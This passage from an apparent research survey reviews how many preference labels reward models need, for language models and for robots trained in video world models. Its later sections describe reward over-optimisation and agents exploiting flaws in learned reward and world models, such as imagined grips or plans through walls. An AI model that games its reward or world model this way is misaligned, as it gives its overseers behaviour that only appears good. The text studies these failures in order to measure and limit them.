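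*Llama 2* (2023) describes a family of language models from Meta, whose developers collected human comparisons every week. They set aside 1,000 examples from each batch to test their reward models, which is more than the whole training set for one of the robots. The reward models generally became more accurate with more data, and their accuracy hadn't levelled off.

These totals are what developers chose to collect, not the minimum that would have worked. Stiennon and colleagues measured the effect of extra labels by training reward models of different sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the labels raised accuracy by about 1.1%, so an eightfold increase added only about 3%. Doubling the number of parameters raised accuracy by about 1.8%. By these figures, doubling the network's size improves accuracy about as much as roughly tripling the number of labels, since $2^{1.8/1.1}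 \approx 3.1$.

This trade-off between network size and labels is only indirect evidence that a better pretrained network needs fewer labels, because the larger networks differed in capacity as well as in what they had learned from text, and the experiment didn't separate the two. The labels also improved the summaries a good deal. People preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on them to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a network ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

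The reward model also worked on summaries of news articles, for which it had no labels. The larger version agreed with people 66.5% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%). Such low agreement between people helps explain why developers collect so many comparisons. If a third of answers were wrong at random, each would carry at most 0.08 bits of information, compared with 0.53 bits if a tenth were wrong. But real disagreement is partly due to differences in taste, which more labels won't average out.

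### Learning from votes before asking anyone

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, tried to reduce the number of new labels with an extra stage, which they called preference model pretraining. It comes after ordinary pretraining and before the reward model sees the comparisons that the developers have commissioned. The data come from judgements that people had already made in public:

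- 5.8 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the better answer has more votes or the questioner's acceptance
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by votes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism

Askell and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward models on seven smaller datasets, including the summary comparisons of Stiennon and colleagues. With 500 labelled pairs, the extra stage clearly improved accuracy for networks above about one billion parameters but not for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large networks still benefited, but less. Askell and colleagues report the benefit as a gain in accuracy at a fixed number of labels. Their results show that the extra stage reduces the number of labels needed to reach a given accuracy, but not by how much.

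Askell and colleagues found a better training task than ranking texts by votes. They split each ranked pair into two simpler questions, which asked whether "good" or "bad" described the better text and whether "good" or "bad" described the worse one. Compared with training on the rankings, this raised later accuracy by about 5% with 500 labelled pairs and 2% with 5,000. They suspected that a detailed ranking learned from votes can conflict with the one people want later, so the network first has to unlearn it. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 symbols and pretrained networks on increasingly scrambled versions of it. Networks pretrained on more scrambled versions needed more labels to learn the true ranking, and beyond a certain point pretraining was worse than none. A reward model that has already learned the wrong preferences can therefore need more labels to learn the right ones.

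Another of their experiments comes closer to the question about world models. During the extra stage, they trained the network on a sum of two losses:

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{preferences}} + \mu L_{\text{next token}}.$$

The second term rewards the network for predicting the better text of each pair. The extra stage didn't help when it used only this term. With only the first term, the network learned faster from the first few labels but later fell behind a network trained without the stage. Only the two terms together helped consistently. Askell and colleagues think that a network trained on preferences alone learns superficial clues such as length, and that having to predict text forces it to use more meaningful features. REED, described earlier, similarly trained its reward model on next-state prediction as well as comparisons.

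Ordinary pretraining may still help reward learning, even though further training on prediction alone didn't help in this experiment. Every network had already been trained on 400 billion tokens, so a little more text could hardly make much difference. But the measured benefit came from adding millions of human judgements, which the developers got for free only because people had voted for other reasons.

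According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers train language models to behave as intended, Bai and colleagues first trained all the reward models for their 2022 assistant on comparisons from these same three websites.

### Fifteen million votes

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took the idea much further in *WorldPM*, training networks of 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange. "World" in the name refers to preferences shared by people everywhere, and the method has no world model in the sense used for the car. The team chose Stack Exchange because 800,000 of its pairs produced better reward models than the same number from Reddit or Quora. Pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board alone worked about as well as pairs from the whole site, even for judging conversations about other subjects.

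Whether more votes helped depended on what the reward model had to judge:

| Test | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|
| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant or incomplete answers | Steady improvement at all three sizes |
| Recognising correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding | None for the smallest network, mixed for the middle one, steady improvement for the largest |
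| Predicting which answer people or GPT-4 preferred | No lasting improvement at any size |

Wang and colleagues attribute the last result partly to style. Early in training, the 72-billion-parameter network and its smaller versions relied heavily on answer length, predicting the voters' choice about 82% of the time when the longer answer had won and 57% when the shorter one had. With more training, they relied less on length, but many of the judges in the tests still favoured long answers. Once Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the largest network did better than the middle one except at predicting GPT-4's choices. More training pairs still brought no improvement, so style explains only part of the result.

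They then fine-tuned the networks on three existing sets of comparisons. The table shows the style-corrected accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter network with and without the training on votes.

| Pairs used for fine-tuning | Users' preferences, without votes | With votes | Mathematics, without votes | With votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
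| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

In both tests, 7,000 pairs with votes beat 100,000 pairs without them, but the table doesn't show how far votes reduce the number of pairs needed, because the three sets differ in quality and subject as well as size. Trained human annotators produced the smallest set, and even without votes it did nearly as well as the set of 100,000 at predicting users' preferences. A fair test would use samples of different sizes from a single set. The table does show that votes tend to help less with the largest set, as Askell and colleagues had found with much smaller numbers of pairs.

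The claim that a good pretrained model needs few labels therefore holds better for some goals than others. A large network can learn from public votes to recognise a correct proof or a planted error. Those votes are less useful for learning which of two acceptable answers a particular group would prefer, so developers still need to ask the group. Even with votes and 800,000 further pairs, the largest network predicted users' choices only 69% of the time. Some of the remaining error must come from disagreement among users, so no network could reach 100%.

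### When do extra labels or larger reward models help?

Accuracy matters because developers use the reward model to improve a policy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) directly measured the quality of the answers that reward models select. They trained reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which came from a separate reward model with 70 billion parameters. A language model wrote 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts, and each trained reward model picked the best answer from samples of various sizes. The 70-billion-parameter model then judged the chosen answers.

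Their theory predicts that the gain over a random answer grows roughly as

$$\text{gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ measures how far the chosen answers may depart from what the language model would normally write. If $K$ is large enough not to matter and the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 40%. The curves they fitted also include a constant, so the measured increase need not be 40%. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well, and slightly better in some tests with noisy labels. Their evidence for strongly diminishing returns is therefore better than their evidence for the square root.

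Diminishing returns help explain why some experiments use few labels while industry uses many. The first few hundred comparisons may bring much of the gain, but a developer with millions of users can still find a small improvement worth paying for. The formula also implies that more optimisation can't replace labels, because once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, moving further from the original behaviour brings no further reliable gain.

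Larger reward models can help even when the policy is small. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies with reward models that generate a written judgment of which of two stories is better. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, story quality kept improving with reward models larger than the policy, at least when the reward models produced their judgments immediately.

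Other reward models wrote out their reasoning first. These were more accurate on a fixed test at every size, yet policies trained with them reached a lower peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two types were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. A further check with another automatic judge was inconclusive overall. Still, the comparisons are a reason to be wary of treating test accuracy as a measure of usefulness. *Llama 2* comes close to doing this when it calls accuracy one of the most important proxies for the final performance of its chat model.

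Raychev and colleagues also give a rare comparison of the same pretrained network before and after it learned from labels. Before any training on story preferences, the 4-billion-parameter network agreed with their reference judge 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. After training on roughly 21,800 labelled pairs, it agreed 83% of the time. Pretraining had evidently not taught this network the judge's preferences, although a larger network might have agreed more often before training on the labels.

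### Labels from models, and checks that need no labels

Both of these 2026 studies used models to label comparisons instead of commissioning new ones from people. Aouad and colleagues used their large reward model as the labeller. Raychev and colleagues' reference judge was a 32-billion-parameter network trained on 21,000 pairs of stories ranked by Reddit votes. It labelled the pairs for the smaller reward models, which then judged new stories throughout policy training. A model trained on a limited number of human votes can thus produce an unlimited number of labels.

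But each step can add errors. The reference judge matched the votes on 79% of new pairs, and the best small network in the comparison above matched the judge on 83%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the small network would match the votes about 69% of the time. This figure is calculated rather than measured, and the match could be lower on stories unlike the judge's training stories. Like SURF's pseudo-labels, machine labels save human time but add no new human judgements.

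For some goals, developers don't need preference labels. A program can run code against tests or compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked on the Qwen language models at Alibaba, say that accurate rules of this kind now cover mathematics and coding, and that retrieved documents increasingly help to check facts. They think developers can supervise most objective qualities with much less use of reward models, but still need them for subjective ones. They write as informed developers and do not count the human judgements that such checks have replaced.

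It also makes the earlier results less encouraging. Training on votes worked best at recognising correct answers, which developers can often check automatically, and helped least with matters of taste, where they have no automatic check and most need human feedback.

### How much carries over to physical environments?

Evidence from language models supports building a reward model on a network that has already learned useful features, and suggests that a larger network can partly make up for fewer labels. It also confirms a problem that Rahtz and colleagues found in their apple-collecting arena, where a reward model's error on held-out labels poorly predicted the agent's performance. Designers in either field therefore need to test both the reward model and the behaviour of the agent or language model trained with it.

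The label counts carry over much less well. Text is full of advice, complaints, reviews and arguments, so a network trained to predict it learns a good deal about what people approve of before anyone labels a comparison. Recordings of a randomly driven car don't contain this information. Robotics also has no obvious equivalent of the millions of votes on Stack Exchange. A reward model for a robot may therefore need more labels than one for a language model with a goal of similar difficulty, even if the robot's world model predicts motion perfectly.

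A language model's reward model also scores the text that the user will read, rather than a prediction that may be wrong. A language model can write thousands of answers for comparison without causing damage, whereas a robot has to risk real mistakes or rely on imagined attempts. Success with language is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a world model has to be before people can usefully judge its predictions.

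Recordings of people doing chores or driving carefully would more closely resemble the text that language models learn from. The recordings show what people choose to do as well as what happens next, so they contain some evidence of what people want.

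## Where do robots trained inside video world models get their reward?

Video gives robotics a source of data on the scale of the text that language models learn from. Predicting how a video continues takes some knowledge of how objects move. Zidan and colleagues cite Meta's V-JEPA 2, DeepMind's Genie and NVIDIA's Cosmos as evidence that large-scale training without labels can produce world models useful for planning and simulation. Designers can now start from a pretrained network instead of paying, as Rahtz and colleagues did, for 160 hours of exploration. They still have to tell the robot what counts as good behaviour, and the systems below do so without asking anyone to compare two clips.

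### Planning towards a picture

V-JEPA 2 (2025) needs no reward model. Meta trained it on more than a million hours of internet video to predict a compressed code for missing parts of a clip. Because it doesn't predict pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details such as the movement of leaves. Internet video doesn't include robot commands, so Meta then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to train a second network that predicts how a robot's actions change the code.

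To set a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. The planner converts it into a code $z_{\text{goal}}$, imagines the outcomes of many action sequences and picks the one that ends closest to the goal:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_H} \left\lVert \hat z_{H+1} - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert.$$

The distance to the photograph takes the place of a reward. Robot arms picked up and placed objects this way in two laboratories where Meta had collected no training data. The method used no comparisons or ratings, so a new task required little more human input than a photograph.

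But a photograph of the goal shows only where a cup should end up, so a robot that swings a full cup past somebody's face scores as well as one that carries it carefully, provided the final images match. The photograph also includes irrelevant details, such as the lighting. People can instead express preferences about how a robot moves by comparing clips.

### Rewards from the simulator

Zhao, Scannell and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist World Model Pre-Training for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, kept the learned reward but got its labels from a simulator. They collected 60,000 trajectories, or 10 million transitions, from the simulated robots of the DeepMind Control Suite and Meta-World. The trajectories contained no rewards and showed behaviour of mixed quality. The robots differ in how many numbers make up an action, so the researchers padded the shorter actions with zeros to train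 a single 280-million-parameter world model for all the robots in each collection.

The agent then practised a task, and the simulator returned the true reward at every step. A reward model learned to predict these rewards, and the policy trained on imagined trajectories. With 150,000 steps of practice, the agents scored about 35% higher across 72 tasks than two standard methods that started from scratch. They matched the scores those methods reached with 500,000 steps on the Control Suite and a million on Meta-World.

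Pretraining therefore reduced the amount of practice and the number of rewards by a factor of roughly three to seven. The remaining 150,000 rewards are far too many for people to supply. At the 1.7 seconds per category that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, labelling them would take 71 hours. A reward model might need only a small fraction of these labels, but the experiment didn't test this.

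The pretrained world model alone often wasn't enough, especially when rewards were hard to find. Zhao and colleagues explain that the reward model learns only from situations the agent has met during practice, whereas the world model can imagine many others. The reward model then gives wrong scores to promising imagined behaviour, and the policy fails to learn from it. To address this, they retrieved old recordings that resembled the new task and started some imagined trajectories from states in those recordings. They also steered the agent's practice towards similar states, so that the reward model would receive labels for them.

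A better world model may not reduce the need for labels. Their reward model already used the world model's features as input, and it still failed on states far from the labeled ones. A larger world model could even require people to label more kinds of situation, because a planner can reach more of them in imagination.

### A success detector inside the world model

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained policies inside a video world model and then ran them on real robots. They started with Wan2.2, a video generator with 5 billion parameters that normally produces a clip from an image and a written prompt. They replaced the prompt with the robot's actions and continued training on recordings of robots attempting the tasks. The resulting world model generates a few frames at a time, adding them to its input before generating the next few.

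Jiang and colleagues started with a robot policy that had learned from human demonstrations to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They improved it by reinforcement learning in imagination. The policy made several imagined attempts at the same task, and training made the actions from the better attempts more likely. A small classifier estimated the probability that the task was complete in each predicted frame. The reward was 1 if that probability was at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

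The classifier learned from images labelled as showing success or not. Jiang and colleagues don't report who labelled them or how many there were, so the human cost of the reward is unknown. They do report the robot data:

| Robot | Demonstrations for the policy | Recordings for the world model | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka Panda | 75 | 360 | 46 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
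| AgileX Piper | 175 | 570 | 14 of 90 | 26 of 90 |

The 360 recordings for the Franka arm contain at most 96 minutes of movement, if they had the same time limit as the later training episodes. That is very little for a video model, and it was probably enough only because Wan2.2 had already learned from other video. Jiang and colleagues didn't test this by training the same network from scratch.

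The improvement varied between tasks. The Franka arm put a banana on a plate in 26 of 30 attempts, up from 11, but its improvement at opening a drawer, from 14 to 19, could easily be chance. The Piper arm has less accurate position sensing, and it folded a towel in only 6 of 30 attempts after training. When training started from a stronger policy, the arm succeeded in 51 of 90 attempts, up from 31.

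The policy can still exploit the world model's mistakes, for instance by earning a reward for an imagined grip that would slip in reality. To limit these mistakes, Jiang and colleagues started some imagined attempts shortly before the point where the policy usually failed, so that errors had fewer frames in which to build up.

They also found that it mattered which policy made the recordings. On two sets of simulated tasks, a world model trained on 1,500 attempts by the original policy led to an average success rate of 75.8%. Adding 1,000 more attempts by that policy raised it to 77.5%, while adding 1,000 by the improved policy raised it to 82.5%. On the real robots, they skipped this second round of collection to save effort and instead recorded policies from several stages of the original training.

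### Labels for partial progress

A success classifier gives no reward for a nearly finished task. Jiang and colleagues therefore also built a reward model for progress, using Qwen3-VL, a network that processes images and text. The model takes four consecutive frames and a description of the task, and assigns a progress level from 0 to 10. The reward is that level divided by 10. Because the task description is part of the input, one such model can in principle score many tasks.

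A program made the training labels from recordings with known outcomes. It gave successful states level 10 and every state in a failed attempt level 0. States before a success got levels 1 to 9, rising steadily as the success approached.

These labels measure progress by how close in time a frame is to success. If a robot reaches neatly for a banana at step 10, drops it at step 40 and gets it onto the plate at step 90, the drop receives a higher level than the reach. If another attempt fails a centimetre short of the plate, all its frames receive 0. But the method requires only the time of success, if any, for each recording. A person labelling all 360 Franka recordings would make 360 judgements, about half the 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for each simulated robot.

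In a comparison on simulated tasks, the progress reward made learning faster at first, but final success rates were similar. It also made imagined practice about three times slower, so the main experiments used the simple classifier. Because the comparison measured only success, it doesn't show whether richer labels would produce a robot that handles things more gently.

### Judging the video instead of the robot

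Researchers also use preferences to improve the world model itself. Someone watching a clip the model generates can judge whether the robot behaved well or whether the events could really happen. A clip of a robot knocking over a vase may be realistic even though the robot behaved badly. If the vase instead floats onto its shelf, it ends up in the right place, but the clip is useless as a prediction.

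In *ReWorld*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for robot videos on about 235,000 preferences, none of which came from people. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 20,000 videos from 1 to 6 on physical realism, plausible robot motion, task completion and visual quality. A program then searched for pairs that differed by at least two points on one criterion and hardly at all on the others, and added some pairs with very large or very small overall differences. At the 7.1 seconds per comparison that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, people would have needed about 460 hours to compare all these pairs.

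The reward model has four small networks, one for each criterion, on top of a frozen video network, and is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss. Five experts annotated 300 videos to test it. It matched their preferences 85.3% of the time overall but only 79.1% on physical realism, the criterion that matters most for a world model.

The training data may partly explain the weaker result on realism. Peng and colleagues describe using GPT-4o to score videos from RH20T, a collection of recordings of real robots. Objects in real recordings don't pass through each other or hover, so a low realism score must reflect either another problem, such as an unstable grasp, or a mistake by GPT-4o.

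Peng and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make a 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos generate videos with higher scores. The algorithm has to know how much more likely the updated generator is to produce a given video than the old one, which is impractical to calculate exactly. They estimate this ratio from the generator's error $L$ when it removes noise from the video:

$$r \approx \exp(L_{\text{old}} - L_{\text{new}}).$$

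If the error on a video falls from 1.2 to 1.0, the ratio is $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. For videos that score better than expected, training raises the ratio, but raising it past 1.2 doesn't improve the training objective any further. This limit keeps the generator from changing too much at once.

On Peng and colleagues' own benchmark, the generator's score rose from 54.4 to 61.9 out of 100. GPT-4o judged the videos and had also supplied the training labels, so the improvement partly reflects closer agreement with GPT-4o. The largest gain over the same generator before reinforcement learning was in robot motion, from 4.2 to 5.6 out of 10, although Peng and colleagues emphasise the gains in physics and task completion. Task completion rose from 6.1 to 6.5. They evaluated only videos and did not control a robot.

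Rewarding a generator for task completion makes sense if its purpose is to illustrate an instruction, but it could be harmful if the generator is a simulator for testing a policy's actions. Such a simulator has to show a banana falling when the robot grips it badly, and training it to show robots succeeding could make a bad policy look good. RENEW instead uses preferences to correct a world model's dynamics.

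### How many of these labels came from people?

In *WorldReward*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied world models in which the user moves a camera through a generated scene with commands such as "forward" or "turn left". They used eight versions of such models to generate 50,000 pairs of videos, each pair from the same image and commands. They then cut the pairs into short chunks and used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge, for about 100,000 of these, which video followed the commands better and which looked better.

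An agent based on GPT-5.5 checked the answers and revised 42.1% of them. Most revisions changed only the written reasoning, but about a third, or 14% of all examples, changed a verdict. Human reviewers examined revised examples and confirmed 87% of the changes. People therefore corrected some of the training labels, but models produced the original answers and the proposed revisions.

For the test set, three people judged each of 760 video pairs on how well the camera followed its commands, on appearance and on motion, giving at least 6,840 human judgements. The trained reward model matched the majority on 77.6%, 81.3% and 73.0% of pairs, compared with 74.2%, 79.9% and 69.5% for GPT-5.5. A model trained mostly on other models' answers can therefore agree with people slightly more often than those models do, at least after careful checking.

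Wang and colleagues used their reward model to improve a world model called HY-WorldPlay 1.5. The world model generated several continuations of the same scene, and each continuation's reward was the share of comparisons it won, with ties counting half. For example, a continuation that beat two of the three others and tied with the third got a reward of 2.5 / 3, or 0.83. Human evaluators and GPT-5.5 both rated the world model's videos higher after this training, for following commands and for visual quality.

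*WorldPhy* relied much more on people. Its four annotators answered yes or no for each criterion. GPT-6 Astra wrote explanations for the violations, and the annotators checked those explanations.

| Reward model for videos | Training labels | People's part in the training labels | Human test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | About 235,000 pairs | None | 300 videos |
| Wang and colleagues | About 100,000 comparisons | Reviewed revised examples | 760 pairs |
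| *WorldPhy* | More than 10,600 ratings | Gave all the ratings | 1,400 ratings |

The *WorldPhy* reward model then scored 13 video generators, and all of them did worst on contact between objects and on how objects move or stay supported. Even the best three showed implausible contact in roughly one video in seven. The version of Wan2.2 that Jiang and colleagues started from showed it in 44% of its videos. They retrained that version on their robots' own attempts, so the figure doesn't apply to their finished world model, but it suggests that video pretraining alone is a poor guide to whether a gripper has really grasped an object.

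### The missing experiment

None of these systems combines a large pretrained world model with a reward learned from a small set of human comparisons. DROPJ learned its reward from 500 comparisons, but its world model covered only a simple racing game. Jiang and colleagues used a large world model and real robots, but their reward detected only success. Peng and colleagues learned a reward from comparisons of robot videos, but GPT-4o made the comparisons, and they used the reward only to improve the video generator.

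Researchers had a practical reason to leave out the comparisons, which would add little to a task like putting a banana on a plate, where success is easy to label. Comparisons become worthwhile when successful attempts differ in ways people care about, such as how neatly a robot folds a towel or how close it moves a knife to someone's hand.

The framework of Jiang and colleagues would be a good place to try this, since it already works with two reward models. Researchers could show people pairs of imagined attempts, train a reward model on a few hundred of their answers and use it alongside the success classifier. To find out whether video pretraining reduces the number of labels needed, they would have to repeat the training with a world model that had learned only from the robot's own recordings, and vary the number of comparisons for both world models.

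People would also need to be able to judge the clips. Both DROPJ users skipped 29% of the pairs even in the racing game. Imagined robots may be harder to judge, because a small error at the fingertips can determine whether an attempt succeeds. The final comparison would therefore have to use real robots, with people who hadn't supplied the training labels judging the robots' behavior.

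## What goes wrong when an agent is optimised against two learned models?

A robot trained in imagination has to be tested in the real world because training favours behaviour that the two models overrate. The reward model can overrate a state, such as a car on the grass, and the world model can predict one that can't occur, such as the car passing through a crash barrier and rejoining the road beyond the bend. An error in the world model can also make the reward model's errors worse, because nobody has labelled anything like a car halfway through a barrier and the reward model has to extrapolate. The bound that Timor and colleagues derived adds the largest error each model makes at any state, and these errors may well occur at states like this one.

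### Why the best of many plans disappoints

Suppose both models are right on average. If a planner uses them to score one random plan, the score is as likely to be too low as too high. But if it scores 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score, the models' errors have probably raised that plan's score.

For a small example, let the true values of the plans vary around an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the world model adds one of 0.8. If everything is independent and normally distributed, the variances add up to 1 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 2, and half of that is error. On average, half of the winning plan's predicted value is then error too. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

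$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)},$$

where $X$ is the true value, $Z$ the total error and $\hat X = X + Z$ the prediction.

| Plans compared | Predicted value of the best | Its true value | True value if 1 plan in 100 goes through the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | −2.52 |
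| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | −5.00 |

In the third column, searching through more plans still helps, although the planner overestimates the winning plan by more. With 1,000 plans, the overestimate is 2.29, of which 0.83 comes from the reward model and 1.47 from the world model.

The last column adds a rare but large error. One plan in 100 leads through the barrier, and the models assign it a value of 10 when its true value is −5. The planner picks such a plan whenever it finds one. The chance of finding one is 10% among 10 plans and 63% among 100, so beyond a certain point comparing more plans makes the outcome worse. Rahtz and colleagues' agent compared 128 plans at each step, which would make the chance 72%.

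### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models, where, of the two learned models, only the reward model can be wrong. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project in place of human labellers and called it the gold standard. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and scored the resulting answers with the gold standard.

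They tried reinforcement learning as well as best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks one. To measure how far each method moved from the original behaviour, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing has changed. For best-of-$n$ it equals $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so picking from 1,000 answers gives 5.9. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold-standard score followed

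$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce it. The peaks, where the derivatives are zero, are at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it predicted results accurately for samples of up to 60,000.

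Larger reward models moved the peak further out and made it higher. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was nearly the same for all sizes, while $\beta$ fell as size increased. As an invented example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak moves from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and its height rises from 1.36 to 1.79.

More labels also raised the gold-standard score and reduced over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues found no equally simple formula for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons didn't help. The threshold probably depends on the task, since Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots learned from 700 comparisons.

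Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original behaviour, like the one Stiennon and colleagues used, had only the same effect on the gold-standard score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work extended these experiments to methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge, so leaving out the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimisation.

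In 2026, Aouad and colleagues supplied the missing rule for how far to optimise with a given number of labels, alongside their square-root law for the achievable gain. The KL divergence should be about $\ln(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. For best-of-$n$, $n$ should therefore grow in proportion to $M$. If 10,000 comparisons justify picking from 100 answers, 100,000 comparisons justify picking from about 1,000. In their experiments, the peak score followed the square-root law quite closely even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels.

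The theory assumes the best possible use of the labels, so with an actual reward model the gain can fall instead of levelling off. Neither group's experiments used human judges or a learned world model, and the gain may peak sooner for an agent that plans inside such a model than it does in these curves.

### Why longer plans can be worse

A world model predicts the second step of a plan from its own prediction of the first, so its mistakes carry forward. If every step has a 1% chance of a serious error, a plan of 50 steps has a 39% chance of containing at least one, and a plan of 100 steps has a 63% chance. Jiang and colleagues compared four video models by measuring the visual difference between imagined and recorded robot videos on a standard scale where 0 means identical. For their own model, which was the most accurate of the four, the difference was 0.047 for videos of 128 frames and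 0.091 for videos of 512.

A slightly blurred gripper may not matter. What matters for choosing a plan is whether the world model ranks the options correctly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation in terms of rankings. Let $J$ be a policy's expected return in the real environment and $\hat J$ its expected return in the world model, with the same reward function for both. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

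$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

The definition copies an earlier one for reward hacking, which compares two reward functions in the same environment.

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when an agent can adjust its action probabilities freely, at least with finitely many states and actions. Unless the world model ranks all policies in the order of their real returns or gives them all the same value, it reverses the order of at least one pair. The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in the world model and lowers it in reality, the policies before and after the change are a reversed pair. If no such change exists, the two rankings are identical or the world model gives every policy the same value.

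A reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal can exceed some tolerance $\varepsilon$. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states. The safe horizon is

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

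or at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon/\delta}$ as a rule of thumb. It counts the steps that matter after discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With a tolerance of 1 and an error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps with the same tolerance requires an error of 0.01%, so planning about ten times as far takes a world model a hundred times as accurate.

This is a worst case, in which the errors fall where they do the most damage. Many world models will be safe for longer plans, but very short plans have a drawback too. In the racing example, a planner that looked only one step ahead chose full gas into the bend.

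### Asking people which clip is realistic

When people judge imagined clips, their approval can reinforce model exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of a maze whose world model lets the agent teleport through walls. One imagined route reaches the goal in seven steps by going around a wall, and another takes three steps by going through it. A person asked which route is better may choose the shorter one, even though they would reject it if asked which is more realistic. The reward model then learns to favour the shorter route, which makes the planner even more likely to choose a path through the wall.

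In the experiments with real people, DROPJ's users could skip impossible clips, which gave some protection against this. But the reward model still has to extrapolate a value for the impossible state, and skipping the clip doesn't correct the world model's error.

RENEW uses answers about realism to correct the world model itself. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces a clip's total reward with the logarithm of the probability that the world model assigns to the clip:

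$$\ell(\sigma) = \sum_t \log p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(\ell(\sigma^1) - \ell(\sigma^2))\right)}.$$

Suppose the agent walks into a wall, and the world model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the agent passing through and 0.2 to it staying put. The predicted chance that a person finds staying put more realistic is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. If the person chooses staying put, the loss is 1.39, and training makes that outcome more probable relative to passing through. The answer contains no information about what the person wants, so the corrected world model can be used for any task.

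However, each answer provides at most one bit of information, while the world model has to predict every part of the next state. Bhamidipaty and colleagues first tried to train world models from scratch on such answers, using four small puzzles. A program that knew the true dynamics gave the answers by choosing the prediction closer to the truth. The table compares the resulting prediction errors with those from ordinary training on observed transitions.

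| Puzzle | 1,000 observed transitions | 1 million realism labels |
|---|---|---|
| Maze, 10 × 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| Sliding tiles, 5 × 5 | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 2048 (merging numbers) | 1.21 | 1.20 |

A million labels therefore did about as well as a thousand transitions in Sokoban and 2048. In the sliding puzzle the labels did far better, so fewer might have been enough to match the transitions. Even so, labelling is a very slow way to learn dynamics. At the 7.1 seconds per comparison that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured, a person would need nearly 2,000 hours to give a million labels.

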